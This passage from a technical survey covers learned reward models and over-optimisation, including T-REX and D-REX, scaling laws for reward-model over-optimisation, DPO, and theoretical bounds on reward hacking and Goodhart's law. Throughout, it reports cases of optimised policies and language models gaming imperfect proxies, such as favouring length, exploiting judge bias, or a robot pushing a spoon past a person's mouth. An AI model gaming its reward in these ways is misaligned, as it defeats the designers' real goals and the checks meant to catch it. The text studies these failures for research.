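A year before Harb and colleagues published their cart-pole result, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used a learned reward to exceed the best returns in their training data, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, takes recorded episodes ranked from worst to best and trains a network to give each state a reward, so that better episodes have higher totals. Cutting the episodes into short excerpts yields thousands of training pairs from a dozen recordings. PPO then trains a new policy in the simulator to maximise the learned reward.

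The demonstrations came from partly trained agents. On HalfCheetah, the best of the nine worst demonstrations travelled 12.5 units, and the T-REX policy travelled 46.9. On Hopper, the distance rose from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the 15.9 that PPO reached with the true reward.

Brown and colleagues also tested eight Atari games and compared predicted with true returns on episodes much better than any demonstration.

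| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy | Predicted returns beyond the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | accurate |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | poor |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | poor |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | poor |

The predictions can be called "accurate" only in a limited sense, because the team rescaled the predicted returns to the range of the true ones before plotting them. The plots therefore show whether predictions kept rising with the true return, but not whether the predicted values were correct. The policy scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three training runs.

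In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side won decisively. On Ant, where predictions tracked true returns less closely, the T-REX policy travelled 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. Q*bert was an exception, as the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration despite poor predictions. PPO had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed.

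T-REX also worked with imperfect rankings. When paid online workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their majority choices agreed with the true scores between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. The resulting policies still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The policy for Enduro, which had the least accurate labels, scored almost nothing.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which generates its own rankings. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, makes it act at random for varying fractions of the time, and ranks episodes with more randomness lower. Policies trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On the ninth, Pong, the score fell from 14 to −9.5.

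Some of the Atari gains can be explained more simply as the result of rewarding survival. Both methods squash the learned reward to between 0 and 1 in these games, so every extra step earns something, whatever the network has learned. Brown, Goo and Niekum therefore trained a comparison agent with a reward of 1 per step. It beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, scoring 17,074 points in Q*bert against D-REX's 22,544. But it scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where an agent can survive indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX beat the best demonstration in both, so its learned reward must have reflected more than survival.

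Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition under which the new policy must beat the average demonstration. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and is wrong by at most ε in every state, the demonstrations must fall short of the optimal return by more than

2ε/(1 − γ) + ε_Φ,

where γ is the discount factor and ε_Φ measures how differently the new policy and the optimal one encounter the features. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 2. Poor demonstrations are therefore the easiest to beat. The condition is hard to use in practice, since a small ε_Φ means that the new policy already behaves much like the optimal one.

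Later checks were less favourable. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) measured the correlation between D-REX's learned reward and the true reward. It was about 0.85 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Ant, but the paper gives contradictory figures for Hopper, 0.80 and −0.02. They attribute the weakness to the fact that D-REX uses noise levels only to rank episodes. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% have the same order as 0%, 50% and 100%, so the training loss places the middle episode halfway between the others in both cases. Their own method first estimates how performance falls as noise increases, and its correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97.

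*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports failures of learned reward models even with 52,326 comparisons and high test accuracy. In one task, a robot arm brings a spoon to a person's mouth. The reward model chose the better of two unseen episodes 97.6% of the time. Policies trained on it had an average learned reward of 277, compared with 124 for policies trained on the true reward, but their true reward was −27, compared with 129.

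Almost every training episode approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon's distance in front of the mouth fell as the episode improved. The network had learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the optimised robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. This is the straight-line continuation described earlier, here in an interpretable feature. In another task, scratching an itch, the reward model had 92.8% test accuracy, but policies trained on it succeeded 1.3% of the time.

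### A gold model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation in language models requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

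One of their examples asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten responses, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for individual questions rise and fall irregularly like this, and the regular curves appear only in averages over many questions.

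Gao and colleagues plot those averages against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. With the starting policy's score set to zero, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later bends down. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold for very small d.

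"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on data with n up to 1,000, then tests it with n up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the initial policy. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. The paper reports finding no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### Where the gold score peaks

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

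d = α/(2β),

where the gold score is α²/(4β). By twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That is a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take d = 5, or 25 nats, and about 200 billion responses. Best-of-n sampling can pass its peak at an affordable n, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so going much further quickly becomes impractical.

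For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

At the peak, the gold score is β times d. The gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5 with a gold score of 1.8. Reducing β to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the score to 3.1. Because the peak distance depends exponentially on 1/β, a modest improvement in the proxy can allow much more optimisation.

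Reinforcement learning also has no practical barrier like the compute needed for sampling. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, rose nearly in proportion to the number of steps.

The earlier example with 10,000 false slopes had a true gain of t − 0.02t². This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with α = 1, β = 0.02 and a peak at 25. The resemblance is only weak evidence of a shared cause, since almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak. Reinforcement learning, which moves a policy step by step as ascent does, produced a curve that falls more slowly than a parabola.

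### What moves the peak

Larger proxies produced higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved on a single pass through 2,000, but four passes through the same 2,000 did not.

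Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise more. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

At any given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping early. Some of COMs' advantage on the Hopper task may also have come from stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result could depend heavily on their training settings.

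Fresh labels are another remedy, similar to refitting a return predictor during a climb. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained proxy for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The new term, βd ln k, grows slowly, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this formula without testing it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes retraining on updated feedback as slowing over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

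An imperfect proxy does not have to produce a peak in the true reward. As with return predictors, a constant error does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among sampled responses, in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

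### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model for an optimiser to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable, relative to the starting policy π₀, than rejected ones. The trained policy π then defines an implicit reward for each response y, a constant times ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

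Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rate rose with KL divergence and then declined. Under a weak constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter model usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models declined most, and the largest trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

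Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a parabola in the divergence itself. But a parabola in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a peak but don't determine the curve's exact shape.

The explanation is similar to the one for the Hopper data, which left some slopes undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the second over the first. If the starting policy gave those two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. They could have 50% each, or 0.1% each with 99.8% on the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability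 to responses outside the data. On the summaries, the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward at predicting people's choices had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy.

### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The policy may move at most K nats from the starting policy, and the training data contain M comparisons. They prove that the real gain in average reward is at most

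σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the chance that any given response is a suitable answer to the current prompt.

K limits the gain because the starting policy chooses responses without regard to their true reward. For any positive t, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the roughly 2pM compared responses that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows no faster than √(2 ln N), which also limits the overestimate when choosing from a list.

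More comparisons therefore raise the ceiling very slowly. If p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 5.16σ, and 3,000,000 allow up to 5.59σ, an increase of 8%. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies for which the gain is within a constant factor of the ceiling. They recommend increasing K in proportion to ln(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger K risks over-optimisation.

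Their experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters gave the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each of 1,000 training prompts contributed 300 pairs of responses. The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They used the proxies to pick the best of n responses, with n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n.

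For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The experiment therefore clearly rules out rapid growth. A curve in ln M fit almost as well as √(ln M), explaining 99.0%, but √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. When the team added realistic noise, which reversed a third of the labels, the fits explained only 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, and ln M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

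Because a and b were free to take any value, the fit tests the shape of the formula but not the height of the ceiling. With p = 1, a limit of 8 nats would hold the ceiling at 4σ from about 1,500 comparisons onwards, but the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Either p is much smaller in practice, or the proxies learn much less from each comparison than the proof allows. The number of training prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from two to 1,000, so some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts. The formula limits the best achievable gain but does not describe how the true score falls after the peak.

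### Reward models and return predictors compared

| | Return predictor | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | a whole policy | a response, a state or an episode |
| Source of labels | returns measured in episodes | choices by people or by a stronger model |
| Usual optimiser | gradient ascent on the policy's weights | reinforcement learning or best-of-n |
| Measure of distance | no standard one | KL divergence from the starting policy |
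| Check on the truth | new episodes | new judgements |

Predicting a policy's return is harder than predicting reward because the prediction must account for everything that follows from the policy's actions, and ascent relies on that prediction alone. T-REX learned only the reward. Its policies then played 50 million frames of the real game, which supplied the consequences of each action. A reward model produces a false gain only when the policy actually behaves in a way the model overrates, whereas a return predictor can produce one by overrating a list of weights or a fingerprint.

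The two kinds of label also have different errors. More episodes reduce the noise in a measured return, but more pairwise comparisons don't remove a bias that the judges may share. If every judge favours long answers, a reward model trained on more comparisons will score long answers higher more reliably. Pairwise comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the score, so a reward model's score is not a predicted return, unlike the output of a return predictor.

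KL divergence has an advantage over distance in weights because it depends only on what the policy does. The cart-pole policies (1, 0) and (1000, 0) always choose the same actions, so the divergence between them is zero. But KL divergence is poorly suited to the published ascents. Harb and colleagues' Swimmer policies are deterministic, and the divergence between two deterministic policies is infinite if their actions differ at all. For stochastic policies, computing the divergence properly requires running new episodes to find the states that the new policy visits.

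Staying close to the starting policy also limits improvement more in an ascent than in optimising a language model. A language model can usually write a reasonable answer before it is optimised against a reward model, so a limit of a few nats leaves plenty of useful choices. The cart-pole ascents started from random policies, which had almost no useful behaviour to preserve.

Return predictors are clearly easier to check than reward models. Anyone who can run the policy found by climbing the predictor can measure its true return, whereas people usually build a reward model because they can't measure the true reward this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts, among other checks, whatever its reward-model score.

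Many recent systems use a language model as the judge, grading each response against a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias instead of the true reward. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A fixed bias in either judge cannot make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. But if training increases a bias that both judges share, both sets of scores can rise while the real quality of the responses falls.

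## Which kinds of Goodhart failure apply

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. Most writers now state Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops measuring well once people make it their target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. In all of them, someone tries to increase a goal by increasing a proxy for it. With a return predictor, the proxy is the predicted return Ĵ(θ) and the goal is the actual return J(θ).

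### The four kinds

Regressional failure requires only noise. The optimizer's curse, which inflates the best of 1,000 predictions, is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable with any inexact proxy. A forum reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that it is just irreducible error and beside the point of Goodhart's law, which is about things going unexpectedly wrong.

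Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches places where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the proxy is too simple, but this does no harm within the data. In the earlier example of the one-weight policies, the fitted straight line misses the curve that eventually makes the return fall. In the second, the relationship changes at some boundary. In the earlier example with the hidden half of the weights, the predictor is exactly right until the average weight reaches 0.6, where a different formula begins to apply. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. An ascent that leaves the training data is therefore exposed mainly to extremal failure.

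Causal failure arises when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. A teacher who alters test scores, for example, raises them without any learning. The same failure could occur when a predictor is trained on policies saved at different stages of ordinary training, as in the Hopper data. Longer training usually raises a policy's return, and it can also enlarge the weights, as Bohlinger and Peters found, so the predictor may learn to associate large weights with high returns. Ascent would then enlarge the weights directly, without the training that made the earlier policies good. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for language models: informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favour length.

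A policy's weights fully determine its expected return in a given environment, so there is no hidden cause for a raw-weight predictor to miss. Such a predictor could learn to distinguish weight size from skill if its data included some badly trained policies with large weights. Causal Goodhart fits fingerprints better, because actions in a few probing states do not determine the return. Among ordinarily trained policies, good actions in those states accompany good actions elsewhere, but ascent may improve the probing actions and leave the others bad.

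Adversarial failure, in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, requires an agent with its own goals, which gradient ascent lacks. Gradient ascent can still find inputs that resemble adversarial examples because, as *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) argues, the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. This looser kind of failure doesn't always occur. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on a learned score performed well, contrary to the expectation that it would produce bad adversarial designs. A strictly adversarial case would be a contest in which a predictor ranks the entries and competitors tune their policies to fool it.

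### Misestimation and misspecification

A return predictor can estimate the right quantity badly, or it can estimate the wrong quantity. If J*(θ) is what the designer actually wants, the total error is

Ĵ(θ) − J*(θ) = [Ĵ(θ) − J(θ)] + [J(θ) − J*(θ)].

The first bracket is misestimation, the prediction error discussed so far. The second is misspecification, a fault in the reward that defines J.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. The optimised cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up the traffic already on the motorway but leaves everyone else waiting. Suppose a return predictor trained on this reward predicts that a policy will raise the average speed by 10 km/h, but new episodes show a rise of 6 km/h.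 Adding those episodes to the training data can correct the overestimate. But more measurements of speed will never reveal that commutes have become longer, so someone has to measure commutes or change the reward.

This predictor estimates return inaccurately, and the return itself is an imperfect measure of the goal. The published cart-pole and Swimmer tests have only the first fault, because their researchers treat the simulator's reward as the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses "misspecification" for any proxy that fails to preserve the true order of preference, which covers both faults even though they need different remedies. Most of the formal work on Goodhart's law concerns a wrong reward, so its conclusions may not hold for a wrong estimate.

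### Results that rely on linear returns

In a finite environment, a policy's occupancy measure, η, is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is η·R, the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, R.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The paper considers sets of policies with some room to vary in every direction, such as all policies that give every action a nonzero probability. It proves that two reward functions can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its discounted visits to each state and action, with the rewards as weights. Each sum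 rises fastest in one fixed direction, so unless the two directions coincide, some change of policy raises one sum and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone, but hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that imperfect but unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour. They also call their definition "arguably too strict", because one misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable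 even if no optimiser would encounter that pair.

The impossibility theorem applies to a faulty reward but not directly to a return predictor, because a predictor's output need not be a weighted sum of frequencies. For example, a predictor could give the true return up to 50 and give 50 for every better policy. This predictor would be imperfect but unhackable, because it would never reverse the order of two policies. Real predictors do misorder some policies, but the theorem does not imply that they must.

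*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same linearity to explain why the true return often rises and then falls. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Steepest ascent on a proxy reward starts in a straight line through the interior. If the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true return rises along this line. When the ascent reaches a face, it has to turn along it, and the new direction may lower the true return.

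Suppose the polytope is a square, with x and y between 0 and 1. The proxy return is x + 0.5y, the true return is x − 0.3y, and gradient ascent on the proxy starts at (0.2, 0.2). It reaches the side of the square at (1, 0.6), by which point the true return has risen from 0.14 to 0.82. It then moves up the side to (1, 1), which raises the proxy return from 1.3 to 1.5 but lowers the true return to 0.7.

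In Karwowski and colleagues' tests on small artificial environments, the true return fell in this way in 19.3% of experiments. Their stopping rule requires an upper bound, ω, on the angle between the proxy and true directions. The rule stops ascent when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin(ω) times the proxy's steepest possible slope. In the square, the angle is 43 degrees and the steepest slope is 1.12, so the threshold is 0.77. The slope along the side is 0.5, so the rule stops ascent at (1, 0.6).

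The rule prevented every fall in the tests, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle. For example, if the true return in the square were x + 0.3y, the same bound would stop ascent at a return of 1.18, although continuing would raise it to 1.3.

This rule transfers poorly to a frozen return predictor because it assumes a fixed limit on the angle and a proxy whose slope decreases along the path. In the example with 10,000 false slopes, the angle between the predicted and true gradients starts at 63 degrees and passes 90 degrees at t = 25. The predicted slope never decreases, so the rule would never stop the ascent.

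### Staying close to a base policy

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether limiting the KL divergence from a starting policy can ensure a gain in true utility. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, arbitrarily small KL divergence and almost no gain in utility.

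Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses raises it by at least as much, with a divergence of 0.002 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy within 0.15 nats of the original could raise the average error by at most 0.55.

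Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the utility and the error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. In one of their examples without independence, utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting for a very high total of utility and error then mostly finds large errors, so the utility stays below about 1.

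The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared mostly light-tailed, although Gao and colleagues had found over-optimisation in similar models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and utility are dependent, so the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, it finds that proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the opposite, "benign" case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful.

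A binned return predictor cannot have heavy-tailed errors on a task with bounded returns, because the prediction and the return are both bounded. For other predictors, light tails alone do not prevent large errors under optimization. In the example with 10,000 false slopes, the errors of random policies are close to normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, yet unrestricted ascent produces errors above 100. A KL limit on a whole population of policies would work well in this example. Within 8 nats of the training population, the false slopes could add at most 0.8 to the average prediction, while the useful weight could add up to 40.

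Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the χ² divergence, which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as the optimised policy having a lower true return than the base policy.

To bound the true gain, one can split the proxy into a multiple of the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. Changing the policy can raise the average remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ². With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy, this gives

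true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can illustrate the bound. In it, a base policy chooses among three responses.

| Response | Chance under the base policy | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between quality and proxy score is 0.88, but the response with the highest proxy score is the worst one. Always choosing A gives a χ² divergence of about 1, at which the bound guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.09; the actual gain is 0.16. Always choosing C gives a χ² divergence of 49, at which the bound allows a loss of up to 0.37; the actual loss is 0.34.

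Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states a policy visits and the actions it takes, because small changes in its actions can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600, and optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced it to −599,000. A KL penalty on the actions gave −73,400, while a χ² penalty on states and actions gave −47,600. Both penalised results use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength required the true reward.

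The bound prevents hacking only where it is positive, and Laidlaw and colleagues say that guaranteeing an improvement is difficult in general. Staying close to the base policy is also not enough if the proxy overrates common behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* constructs such a proxy, and even a limited optimisation method reduces the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a follow-up to Laidlaw and colleagues' work, proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable under that work's definition.

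In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove a closely related bound for robots that choose among random plans using a learned score. The predicted and true gains differ by at most the standard deviation of the score's error across the plans, times √χ². Once that standard deviation reaches that of the scores, no choice of plans can guarantee a gain. In one experiment, they trained the score for a drawer-opening task on 300 human comparisons. Strong search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, whereas the imitation policy that supplied the starting plans opened it in 10 out of 10. Their safest remedy estimated the error from 100 ranked pairs of plans. It avoided severe failure but did not improve on the imitation policy, keeping 86% to 94% of its return on two tasks.

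This bound does not require returns to be linear, so it also holds for a return predictor and a population of policies. Experimenters could run a sample of the policies, estimate the spread of the prediction error, and limit how strongly they favour the best-rated ones. But an ascent usually ends at a single policy outside the population. The χ² divergence is then infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee.

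### Large outcome spaces

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximises a proxy reward that its designer fixed in advance. They assume that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, and that these rewards are unrelated to what the agent can achieve. Under these assumptions, keeping the agent's average true reward above a safety threshold, V, requires the proxy to contain at least

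(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward function, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over environments. The bracket reflects how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the many alternatives that the proxy must cover, since most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the designer must supply about 2.3 million bits.

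Marklund and colleagues also prove "Goldilocks' Law": under a mild condition, even a small amount of information allows some proxy to beat the best uninformed policy, if the agent optimises it only moderately. The main weakness of the first theorem is that it assumes independence, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the requirement stays large if each group is also hard to attain. They leave more realistic generalisation to future work, and suggest that updating the reward while the agent acts could avoid the problem.

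A return predictor has nearly the opposite weakness. The reward it predicts may be right, but it captures only part of how policies behave in the environment. The returns of different policies are also far from independent. If they were, the returns of bad Swimmer policies would contain no information about those of good ones, and ascent could have passed the best of the bad policies only by luck. The theorem becomes relevant when the reward itself is wrong, because correcting the predictor's errors can then make the outcome worse, as ascent gets better at finding policies that collect the wrong reward.
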